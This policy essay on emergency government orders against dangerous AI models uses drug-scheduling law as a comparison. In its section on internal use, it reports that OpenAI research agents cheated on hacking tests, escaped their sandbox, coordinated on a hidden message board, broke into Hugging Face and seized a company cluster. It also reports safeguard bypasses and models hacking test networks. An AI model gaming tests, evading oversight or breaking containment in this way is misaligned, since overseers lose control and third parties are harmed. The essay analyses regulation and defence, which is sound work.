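The 12 successes are about as strong evidence of repeatability as a small test can provide. If the runs were independent and GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, 12 straight successes would happen less than one time in 20. Both Astra models also did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen that in its ranges before and said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

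The conditions limit what the numbers mean. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the main ones:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no passwords.

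The last condition is fairly realistic, because real attackers often start with some kind of foothold. Martin reported that during security evaluations last summer, models from four companies reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI plans to test the two stages separately, once from outside the network and once from a foothold inside it.

A regulator could infer from these results that the underlying model can break into a reasonably well-secured network cheaply and without help when nobody is defending it. That matters for internal use, for theft of the weights and for any customer who gets a version with fewer refusals. AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show how much more a model can do.

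AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, so a regulator could not infer from them what an ordinary customer can get from the public version. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and OpenAI said it then launched the model with tighter protections. The results also don't show whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access or do lasting damage on a live network.

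In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past the model's own refusals, leaving the separate filters and account monitoring to catch it. The share of attacks that would fail could be higher than 91.5 percent, because a completed attack takes many steps, or lower, because an attacker can rephrase and retry.

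The missing experiment is a test of the public version on the same network, with its safeguards on and skilled testers given a fixed time to get around them. If the testers succeeded, a regulator would have most of what it needs to justify restricting public access, though their failure would not prove that the safeguards are secure.

Timing is a harder problem. GPT-6 Astra had been public for almost three months when AISI published its results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on November 17. If those tests had justified an order before release, officials might have had only four days to write one.

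### Added risk

A restriction helps only to the extent that people can't get the same capability elsewhere. Officials can estimate how much risk a new model adds by comparing its success, time and cost on a task with those of the best models already available and, where possible, of skilled people working without AI.

Astra clearly adds some capability beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol never solved Zero Energy, although AISI notes that it might have done so with more time or different prompting. AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models on this range, so how much Astra adds beyond them is unknown. A regulator who wanted to restrict Astra would need that comparison, which was also central to the June dispute over Fable.

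Any advantage may be short-lived. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's. AISI's explanation was that hacking ability increasingly arises from general improvements in programming and autonomy, rather than from training for it specifically. If so, rivals that make the same improvements should expect the same hacking ability.

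Open models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. One test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models but $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI has warned that such comparisons can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. If the seven-month lag held, open models would match GPT-6 Astra around April 2027. An order against Astra would then give defenders some months to patch their systems, but it would not keep the capability out of circulation permanently.

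Officials can also miss a growing danger if they compare each model only with the one before it. Each step may be too small to justify an emergency order, even though the last model is far more dangerous than the first. To avoid this, they could compare each model with what is available today, to see whether an order against one company could work, and with what was available a year earlier, to see whether the government needs a wider response.

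### Waiting for harm or acting on a forecast

The DEA mostly waits for harm, so some people get hurt before it acts, but its evidence concerns real events. This approach works less well for AI if the first serious incident could be very large.

Forecasts have their own problems, as the past six months of warnings about hacking show. In June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. By September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC reported a rise. The warning was right about the direction, but an official who had used it to justify an order in June would have had little evidence of increased attacks for the first few months. The later attacks also relied largely on tools that an order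 against a frontier developer would not have covered.

OpenAI acted on a forecast. Before it had finished assessing Astra, it decided that it could not rule out the "Critical" level and began strengthening safeguards. Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out is a sensible rule for a company deciding about its own product, but it would be a poor legal test for a government. An agency with no testing staff could restrict almost anyone, because the less officials know about a model, the less they can rule out.

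It would be better to require more evidence for longer orders. One well-documented result and a plausible path to severe harm could justify a restriction of a few weeks. During that time, officials would have to get a second team to try to reproduce the result, test the model in the form that people can actually use, and compare it with available alternatives. Any extension should depend on what they find. Section 8's separate provisional and final orders would fit this arrangement, though the bill doesn't require these tests.

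Officials can also settle part of the argument before an emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) recommends that regulators require developers to commit in advance to specific precautions once a model crosses a stated capability threshold. It describes a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release. A published threshold would make it harder for an official to invent a standard for a company he dislikes. But the Zero Energy results show the weakness of fixed thresholds. AISI spent five months building a test that it expected to last, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

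### Comparing the triggers

Temporary scheduling sets no minimum amount of harm, but the FRONTIER Act does, and its figures are close to those used elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and consider this threshold consistent with California's Senate Bill 53 and the top tier of China's disaster relief plan.

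Other rules use different triggers for different purposes. The California and European entries below concern how fast a developer must report an incident, and OpenAI's threshold applies to the company's own precautions.

| Trigger | What it covers | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Many smaller attacks, espionage, lost business without damaged property |
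| California's Senate Bill 53, 24-hour reports | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Purely financial harm, however large |
| European code of practice, two-day reports | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A long and costly outage that engineers can eventually repair |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | Ability to attack well-protected systems | Weaker models that attack poorly protected systems in large numbers |

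The FRONTIER Act's "single incident" rule probably leaves the most important gap in its coverage of hacking. Suppose criminals used a model to take $3 million from each of 1,000 companies. They would take $3 billion in total, but if each theft was a separate incident, none would come near the threshold. It is also unclear whether stolen money or encrypted files count as property damage. Congress could close the single-incident gap by requiring the government to add together the damage from incidents that use the same capability within, say, a month. The rule as written does keep the government from calling ordinary cybercrime a catastrophe, and a looser rule would need some other limit to prevent that.

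OpenAI's threshold, by contrast, rests on something testers can measure, so nobody has to estimate how many people would die. But it takes no account of access, and a model that reaches it may be confined to a laboratory. A workable trigger would probably need both a tested capability and a reasoned estimate of harm. The Zero Energy results would provide much of the evidence for the capability but little for the estimate of harm, since the invented company had no patients or power stations.

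### When an order is worth its cost

Officials can set out the trade-off with a simple calculation. Let *C* be the cost of the order, *H* the harm it is meant to prevent, *f* the fraction of that harm it would actually prevent, and *p* the probability that the harm would happen without the order. On average, the order prevents *p × f × H* in harm, so it pays for itself when

*p > C / (f × H)*

As a hypothetical example, suppose an order costs $1.5 billion in lost work and sales and targets an attack that would cause $50 billion in harm. If the order would prevent the attack completely, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the attack is more than 3 percent likely. If attackers could use other models and the order would prevent only a fifth of the harm, the attack would have to be more than 15 percent likely.

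| Share of the harm prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| All | 3% |
| Half | 6% |
| One fifth | 15% |
| One tenth | 30% |
| 3 percent | 100% |

At the bottom of the table, the order would not be worth issuing even if the attack were certain. Added risk therefore matters as much as the size of the feared disaster.

The order is harder to justify if officials ignore its effect on defenders. Suppose it prevents 20 percent of the expected harm, but the loss of patching work adds back 5 percent of the total. The net reduction is then 15 percent, and the break-even probability rises from 15 to 20 percent. If exempting vetted defenders avoided that loss and also cut the cost of the order to $750 million, the break-even probability would fall to 7.5 percent.

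The same hypothetical order would fail the calculation if it prevented only the smallest property loss that qualifies under the FRONTIER Act. It would cost $1.5 billion to prevent $1 billion in damage, a net loss even if the damage were certain to occur without it. An official could therefore meet the legal test with an order that does more harm than good.

Nobody will know *p* precisely, and two honest experts might put it at 1 percent and 20 percent. Many people would also accept somewhat higher average losses to avoid a small chance of mass death, and a calculation based on average losses ignores that preference. Making officials write down their estimates is still useful because critics can then dispute them. In June, neither Anthropic nor the public had any estimates to dispute.

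### Who should decide, and how mistakes show

The Secretary of Commerce is a reasonable choice to sign an order, since somebody answerable to the president and Congress should take responsibility for shutting down a product that millions of people use. Someone else should make the technical judgment. Britain already separates the two jobs to some extent. AISI measured what the Astra models could do, and in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC drew practical conclusions for organizations. AISI describes itself as a research organization, and it did not have to argue for or against a ban in its report.

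In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could play a similar part, but it belongs to the Secretary's own department. A law could require the center to give a written assessment and the Secretary to explain any disagreement with it. This would keep the Secretary from quietly ignoring the testers, and it would avoid a veto, which might be too slow in an emergency. The Secretary should also have to consult the developer, which may be able to fix the problem within days, and an agency that defends civilian networks, which would know what defenders stand to lose.

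Giving test results legal force could make them harder to get. AISI could test an unreleased model with its safeguards off because OpenAI cooperated. A company may hesitate to offer such access if one bad result could take its product offline. Lawmakers could make access compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would do so for outside auditors, who could see unredacted records at any time, but only at very large developers.

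Whoever decides will sometimes get it wrong. Dangerous capabilities that they miss tend to come to light later, though sometimes the victim notices first. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the AI platform Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an automated attack on its systems, and that OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models were responsible. Models at OpenAI had also been using a secret message board to cheat on security tests, and staff did not notice for weeks, according to *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (The Washington Post, 2026). Rules requiring fast reporting would help. California requires reports of the most urgent incidents within 24 hours, and New York's RAISE Act requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

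False alarms are much harder to detect. If no attack comes during an order, the order may have stopped it, or nobody may have been planning one. One sign of a false alarm is that a second team fails to reproduce the original result. Another is that a rival's model with the same capability stays on the market for months without the predicted harm, though this is weaker evidence because a real danger can, by luck, cause no harm for a while.

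Officials could learn more if each finding stated how likely they thought the harm was without an order, and by what date. They should record the same forecast when they examine a capability and decide not to issue an order. With only a few orders in a decade, these cases may make up most of the record, and they are the only ones that show what happens without an order.

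## Defining what the order restricts

An AI capability is harder to define in an order than a drug is, because it is less fixed. A DEA order names a molecule, and a chemist can test a powder for it. What a model can do depends not only on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) but also on its safeguards, its tools, how much computing time it gets and how people prompt it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners, though both shared one underlying model.

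Model size alone also can't define what the order restricts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents behind most of the activity used very large amounts of computing time for reasoning and shared their discoveries with one another. A test of a single agent with an ordinary amount of computing time might have revealed much less.

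### What an order could name

Officials have roughly four choices.

| What the order names | Who can tell whether it applies | How people could evade it | Lawful activity it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The developer and its customers, at once | Retrain it slightly and rename it, or switch to a rival's model | All ordinary work with that model |
| Every model above a test score | Only someone who has run the test | Train a model to fail, or test it with too little computing time | Work with capable models that nobody has misused |
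| A type of use | The user; the developer has to guess from the text | Lie about the purpose, or split the task between accounts | Security work that looks like an attack |
| A way past the safeguards | The developer, once somebody shows it the method | Reword the request | Harmless requests that resemble the method |

An order that names a specific model is the easiest kind to obey, and Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires orders to name one. This approach works best when one company has a clear lead, and badly when rivals' models have the same capability. In June, for example, Anthropic found eight models that could produce the exploit that had alarmed officials.

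An order that defines what it restricts by a test score would treat competitors equally, but a hacking score would also cover the best defensive tools. A 2019 bill in Congress took a similar approach to opioids. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have put "mu opioid receptor agonists" in Schedule I, and its sponsors defined that class by the molecular reactions behind the drugs' effects. The definition would have covered morphine, a standard hospital medicine, along with street drugs.

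The rule would also have to specify the test conditions, including the tools, the spending limit per attempt and the success rate that counts as a pass. "Can solve Zero Energy" is too vague, because the result can depend on how much time the model gets and how testers prompt it. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common way to keep such definitions current, in which Congress sets a general threshold and an agency issues a more technical version that it can update. This approach suits a lasting rule better than an emergency order, because the agency would have to finish the technical version before anyone needed it.

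Restricting a type of use would, in theory, disrupt the fewest people, but a developer has to infer a customer's purpose from the customer's words. An attacker and a defender may submit the same malicious code.

A ban on one bypass is the narrowest choice, but attackers can look for another. It is also useless for a model that the developer runs without safeguards. Officials would do better to list the bypass among the flaws that the order requires the developer to fix.

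The most workable order would probably combine several of these approaches. It could name a model, so the company knows at once that the order applies, and restrict only one capability for certain users, as Section 8 allows.

### Copies, distilled models and successors

An order that names one model doesn't cover near-copies. The DEA faced a similar problem with fentanyl, and in 2018 it issued an order covering fentanyl-related substances as a class, defined by chemical structure. Congress kept that definition in the *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025). The Attorney General can publish a list of substances in the class, but unlisted substances that meet the definition are still controlled.

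Section 8 takes a similar approach to AI when it extends an order to modified copies and distilled models. A chemist can tell from an unknown drug's formula whether it belongs to the class, no matter who made it, because the chemical definition depends on what a substance is. The AI definition depends on where a model came from, so someone with an unknown model file has to trace its history. Comparing weights can often show that one model began as a copy of another, but it won't help with a distilled model, which need not share any weights with the model whose answers it learned from. For that, investigators would need the developer's training records.

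Section 8 covers a distilled model if it draws "in substantial part" on the restricted one. American prosecutors have struggled with similar wording in a 1986 law on drug analogues, under which they must prove that a new drug's structure is "substantially similar" to that of a controlled one. Each jury has to evaluate the technical evidence afresh, and the results are inconsistent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

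A numerical threshold would be easier to apply, because developers could check it against their own records. An order could cover any model that got more than, say, 5 percent of its training examples from the restricted model. The percentage would still be a crude guide to danger, since a few thousand well-chosen examples of hacking could make a model better at hacking than millions of customer-service chats would.

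Section 8 also covers only distilled models that someone develops after the restricted company receives the order. It would not cover a model that a rival finished distilling a week before then.

Any rule based on ancestry will cover some harmless models. For example, a company might use a restricted model's answers to train a small model that only sorts invoices. The small model would descend from the restricted one but have none of its hacking ability. Critics make the same objection to the fentanyl class. R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* argues that chemical structure doesn't reveal whether a substance will act like heroin, like the treatment drug buprenorphine or like naloxone, which reverses overdoses.

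A broad definition therefore needs a quick way to release anything that does not need to be restricted. Several fentanyl bills would have created a faster process for releasing substances that turned out to pose little or no risk, but the HALT Fentanyl Act did not include one. An AI order could cover all descendants at first and release any that an outside tester finds to lack the capability. Release should be much quicker than it is for drugs. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to solve Zero Energy, so a tester could try a descendant on the same task in days, though a failure would not prove that the descendant lacks the capability.

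Successor models are harder to classify. A model trained from scratch is not a modified copy of the company's earlier model, though it may count as a distilled copy if the company used the earlier model's outputs in training. Otherwise the Secretary would have to name it separately. Section 8 lets the Secretary add a model by amending an order, but it doesn't say what evidence an amendment requires. Congress should require a separate finding, because otherwise the Secretary could gradually extend an order against one model to everything the company makes.

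### How severe should the order be?

Once officials know which model they want to restrict, they can choose among measures of increasing severity.

| Measure | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Each customer can do less in a given time | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Stronger safeguards | The developer blocks more requests | Defenders lose help, and someone may find a new bypass |
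| Vetted users only | The general public loses access | Vetting is slow, and thieves can steal approved accounts |
| Withdrawal from sale | All customers lose access | The company can still run the model itself |
| Halt to internal use | Employees and the company's own agents must stop using it | Safety testing stops too, unless the order exempts it |
| Halt to training | The company can't make the model more capable | A finished version may remain in use |

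Rate limits have to be tight to matter, which makes them less mild than they look. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at a median cost of $168, so a spending limit of $840 a month would still allow each account about five such attacks. Limits are more useful against someone who wants to attack thousands of targets, particularly if the developer also checks users' identities.

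The June order went through these measures in reverse. It began with what amounted to withdrawal from sale, moved to access for vetted users on June 26, and ended with a stronger safeguard. If officials had asked for vetted access first, some defenders could have kept working during the talks.

A company can offer a milder measure only if it has built the controls for it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a response that matches the severity of an incident. *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that the bill would initially apply to companies earning at least $500 million from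 AI and to models that used more than $100 million in computing.

The ability to slow or stop a model would not have helped much in June, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A better law would also require developers to have ways to restrict a model by customer, type of request and means of access. They would have to build these controls in advance, since nobody can set up a reliable vetting system in a few hours.

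Officials should also avoid restricting what people may say about a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect American courts to accept a government approval process for releasing models or offering access to them, if Congress authorizes it and the procedure is fair. They think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably doesn't cover model weights. But courts would presume a ban on publishing AI research unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to defend it. An order that stops a company from running a model is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than one that stops its scientists from describing how they built it.

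### Britain's milder emergency ban

Britain also has an emergency drug power, but it treats suppliers harshly and leaves most users alone. Parliament added it to the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* in 2011. A minister can make a temporary class drug order if people are misusing a substance, or are likely to, and the misuse could cause harm. The minister must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an expert body, or have its recommendation. In urgent cases, the minister can consult just the council's chair or a member standing in for the chair. The order lasts up to a year, but lapses sooner if Parliament doesn't approve it within 40 days, not counting long breaks.

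The *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011* exempts drugs under a temporary order from the ordinary ban on possession. Its official notes confirm that simple possession is neither unlawful nor an offense under the drug act. It is still a crime to make, sell, import or export the drug, or to possess it with intent to supply. Police can also search people for it and seize it.

Britain used the power on June 11, 2026, against seven orphines, a group of potent opioids. According to the government's *Circular 002/2026* (2026), investigators had linked orphines to more than 15 deaths in England since the spring of 2025. The advisory council wanted the seven drugs and two broader groups permanently controlled in the strictest class. It recommended only the seven for the temporary order because the evidence of immediate risk was strongest for them. The order took effect six weeks after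 the council's report. Suppliers face up to 14 years in prison, but possession will not be an offense until full control begins.

The British government made its temporary ban narrower and milder than the permanent one it was planning. That seems appropriate when there is still little evidence. A similar AI order would place duties on developers and on companies that sell access. Someone who had only used the model, or had downloaded a copy before the order, would commit no new offense.

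The comparison is limited because people who possess a drug mostly endanger themselves, whereas someone with a capable hacking model can endanger thousands of strangers. But hacking is already a crime, and a possession ban would mainly affect people who don't plan to hack anyone. The British example shows that an emergency ban can work legally without a possession offense, but not that it saves as many lives as one that also covers possession.

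### Why public release is the wrong boundary

An order that only keeps a model off the market would not address dangers that arise from the developer's own use of it. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began inside OpenAI with a research model that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the filters it uses for customers in order to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal server, which turned out to be the weak point in the isolation.

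The trouble had started during training. On May 12 an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who later handled the problem didn't understand its significance. On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, erasing the messages, and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had found a new way to communicate.

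About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

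The agents were looking for test answers. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's monitoring detected the wider activity on July 19, after agents had gained control of one of the company's own research clusters.

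A ban on public release would not have prevented any of this. A halt to internal use might have done so if officials had known about the May incidents, and a halt to training could have come even earlier. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the break-in and later delayed some of its most advanced training runs (OpenAI, 2026).

But a general halt to internal use would also stop the tests that reveal dangerous capabilities. A better order would let testing continue under stricter conditions, such as no route to the internet and live monitoring that can stop a run. OpenAI had believed its test was isolated, so someone outside the project should try to break the isolation before testing resumes.

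In the FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives, deploying a model means making it available to outsiders, except those whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. An order against deployment alone would usefully let independent testers continue, but it would also let a company repeat the July experiment. The bill avoids that gap by covering development and internal use separately. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act also cite the Hugging Face case, but in their announcement they refer to a "deployed" model going rogue. If that bill's legal duties are also limited to deployed models, they might not cover the model that did most of the damage.

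### Open weights and foreign models

All these measures work only if someone can control access to the model, and nobody can once a developer has released the weights. The government's best opportunity to act is therefore before release. The FRONTIER Act treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so an order could stop a company from publishing the weights.

Afterward, an order could still stop the developer from releasing improved versions and, with wider legal authority, stop cloud companies from hosting the model. That would make the model more expensive to use for people without suitable hardware. Criminals with their own machines could keep using it, and the order would mostly inconvenience people who obey it.

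A US order similarly has little force against a foreign developer with no American business, though officials could act against American companies that sell its model. TechRepublic reports that nearly 200 US startups urged the US government not to ban Chinese open-weight models, warning of higher costs and less competition. Such a ban also wouldn't stop attackers abroad from using the models.

OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Once a downloadable model has the same capability, officials will usually gain more by helping defenders patch their systems than by restricting one company.

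### Exemptions

Defenders may need the restricted capability most while an attack is under way. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell the investigators from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

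Hugging Face hosts open models and benefits when people use them, so it has an interest in this story. But it said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and its problem was real. OpenAI added the company to its program for trusted security users only after the attack. An order that requires stronger safeguards should therefore exempt defenders who have already passed vetting and provide a way to approve others within hours.

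Safety researchers need a rule like the one that let registered scientists keep studying 2-FDCK while they applied for permission. The HALT Fentanyl Act contains the same rule. Under the act, a supplier can accept a copy of the application as proof that the scientist may receive the drug, and colleagues at the same institution can often work under one registration. An AI order could let current outside testers continue while officials review their applications, but it would need a separate, quick route for newcomers. Otherwise, only researchers with established ties to the big companies could check those companies' claims.

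Critical services such as hospitals and power companies may have built a model into their daily work and be unable to replace it overnight. TechRepublic warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt customers that have no backup model ready. An order could let critical services keep their existing functions for a short period, with hacking features off, while they move to another model. British ministers can write exceptions into a temporary drug order but don't have to include the usual ones for doctors, dentists and vets. For AI, it would be safer to give critical services this transition period by default and require officials to explain any refusal.

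Every exemption also creates another place the capability could leak from. Officials suspected one of Anthropic's approved partners of ties to China. Exempt organizations should therefore name the people who will have access, keep records of how they use the model, and lose access if they share it.

### Testing the definition

Before signing an order, officials should check that the company can comply in the time allowed. Anthropic couldn't comply with the June letter in time because it couldn't sort its users by nationality that evening. Officials could have learned this from a short call with the company's engineers and chosen a restriction that Anthropic knew how to apply.

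An outsider should also be able to verify compliance. If an order requires a filter on a public model, a tester can open an ordinary account and try requests the filter should block. Checking internal use is harder, because an inspector needs to see which models are running, who started them and whether they can reach the internet. An inspector could check a requirement to run the model only on listed machines with no outside connection, but not an order to "use the model safely".

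Finally, the order should go no further than its finding. Suppose testers find that the public can get working attack code from a model by bypassing its safeguards. That could justify requiring a new filter, or limiting access to vetted users until the filter is ready, but not halting training. If the finding is that agents have escaped during internal tests, officials should restrict those tests but not the company's public products, unless they have evidence that the products can do the same.

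## Giving notice without spreading the danger

After officials have made a finding and defined what an order restricts, they have to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. The company needs notice so that it can correct mistakes and start on a fix. Its customers need time to find a replacement, and everyone else needs enough information to judge whether the government acted reasonably. In 2016, the DEA had to announce its plan to schedule kratom before acting, which led users to object and the agency to drop the plan.

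But notice can also do harm. People may learn the attack from the published reason for a limit, and a waiting period gives them time to copy the model or use it before the limit takes effect.

### Thirty days or ninety minutes

A drug user who hears about a coming ban can stock up, but the stock becomes illegal on the day of the order and eventually runs out. Someone who hears that a hacking model will be withdrawn in 30 days can spend the month hacking. At GPT-6.2 Astra's pace and cost in the Zero Energy test, an attacker who had the model without its safeguards could finish 46 similar break-ins one after another in 30 days for less than $8,000, and could run many more at the same time. A rival could use the month to collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. If the weights were downloadable, anyone who read the announcement would know which file to save.

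The June 2026 order, by contrast, gave Anthropic no formal notice and roughly four hours of informal warning. Anthropic's source put the government's call at 1 pm, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), relying on people briefed on the discussions, put it at 1:15 pm. The 90-minute deadline therefore ran out by 2:45 pm. The letter followed at 5:21 pm and applied immediately.

Anthropic may have had a little more warning, since an official told Axios that talks had begun early that day, and the company had already learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw a national security threat. By any of these accounts, Anthropic had less than a day's warning.

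The lack of information was probably worse than the lack of time. Engineers can rerun a few prompts in an hour if they know which prompts to run. That evening, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it *believed* was the basis of the order, so it was still partly guessing at what it had to fix.

The vague letter also failed to keep the method secret, because Anthropic summarized the method in one sentence of the same public statement. That did little harm to Fable's security, since Fable was going offline anyway, but it shows that officials can't control what the public learns just by leaving the details out of their own letter.

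### Which models can wait

A third design is a provisional order that takes effect immediately, with full notice afterward. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow this in the most urgent cases. Attackers get no waiting period to exploit, but a mistaken order does damage before anyone can correct it. How serious that damage is depends on where the model is.

| Situation | Warning to the developer | Notice to the public |
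|---|---|---|
| Released model on the developer's own servers | A few hours, with the evidence | The same day |
| Unreleased model | Days or weeks, if the developer agrees to keep it contained | When the order takes effect, with the model's name left out if it would attract thieves |
| Weights about to be published | None; officials explain within a day | Once the hold is in place |

A few hours are enough for the developer of a released model to say whether it can comply and whether a narrower measure would work. If attackers are already using the flaw, officials should act without waiting to hear from the developer.

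There is usually more time for a developer to respond when a model is unreleased, because the public can't access it. The European Union's normal minimum of ten working days would be reasonable in that case, but it would be far too long if the danger came from the developer's own use, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in July.

When weights are about to be published, officials should impose the hold before giving notice. A mistaken week-long hold delays the developer by a week, but if officials give a week's warning and the developer publishes on the first day, no later order can undo the release. The DEA's public 30-day wait would therefore be close to useless. The risk of a hold without warning is that officials will use it on thin evidence, so they should have to show the developer that evidence almost immediately.

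### Telling different people different things

People who find flaws in software have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and publishes afterward. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, so the maker can't suppress the report. Amazon took the first step in June when it told Anthropic about the jailbreak.

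An emergency order can't follow this practice fully, because an order on a public model is itself visible. When Fable vanished, users, rivals and attackers all knew that something was wrong. Officials therefore have to say something on the first day, and they need to decide what to tell whom.

The developer should get a confidential technical statement with or before the order. The statement should give the exact prompts or method, the model version, the number of attempts and successes, what the testers obtained and which other models they tried. The developer can then reproduce, dispute or repair the problem. A spoken summary of the kind Anthropic described isn't enough.

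The public statement can be much shorter. It should name the law, the model, the people who lose access, the general kind of danger and the date of the next official report. Just Security said the Commerce Department should publish guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would relieve it and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. Officials could easily have covered the first two in June, while revealing very little to attackers, by saying that testers had got past Fable's hacking safeguards and obtained attack code, and that access would return once a new safeguard blocked the method.

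The third item needs more care. If officials name other models with the same weakness while those models are still online, they tell attackers which models to target next. They could instead say that they are examining competing products, without naming them. This would help counter the suspicion that they had singled out one company, though less than a list would.

Reviewers need a sealed record of everything the officials relied on, including any intelligence that the developer can't see. Officials should fix its contents on the day they sign, so nobody can add better reasons later. An official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. A record sealed on June 12 would show whether those tests came before or after the letter.

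Finally, the public statement should give a date for fuller publication, perhaps 90 days away, or sooner if the developer finishes a fix. After that date officials could still withhold a passage, but they would have to justify doing so. The U.S. House of Representatives bill provides for standards on how companies must justify redactions in their reports under the act, and the government could hold itself to similar standards.

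### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The hardest case so far is a danger that no single maker can fix. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. Its security rests on mathematical problems thought to be too hard to solve in a reasonable time, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding shortcuts.

Some of the results were safe to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two in July. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without putting anyone at risk.

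In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

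On December 2, three federal cybersecurity offices publicly announced discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), both breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets. It also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect the federal standards for these newer methods.

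This thin notice got some defenders moving. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and Google and Mozilla also sped up. But officials had not named the affected algorithms, and outsiders began to guess. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the guesses:

- Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both of the web's main encryption families, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected.
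- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. He inferred that the secret might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
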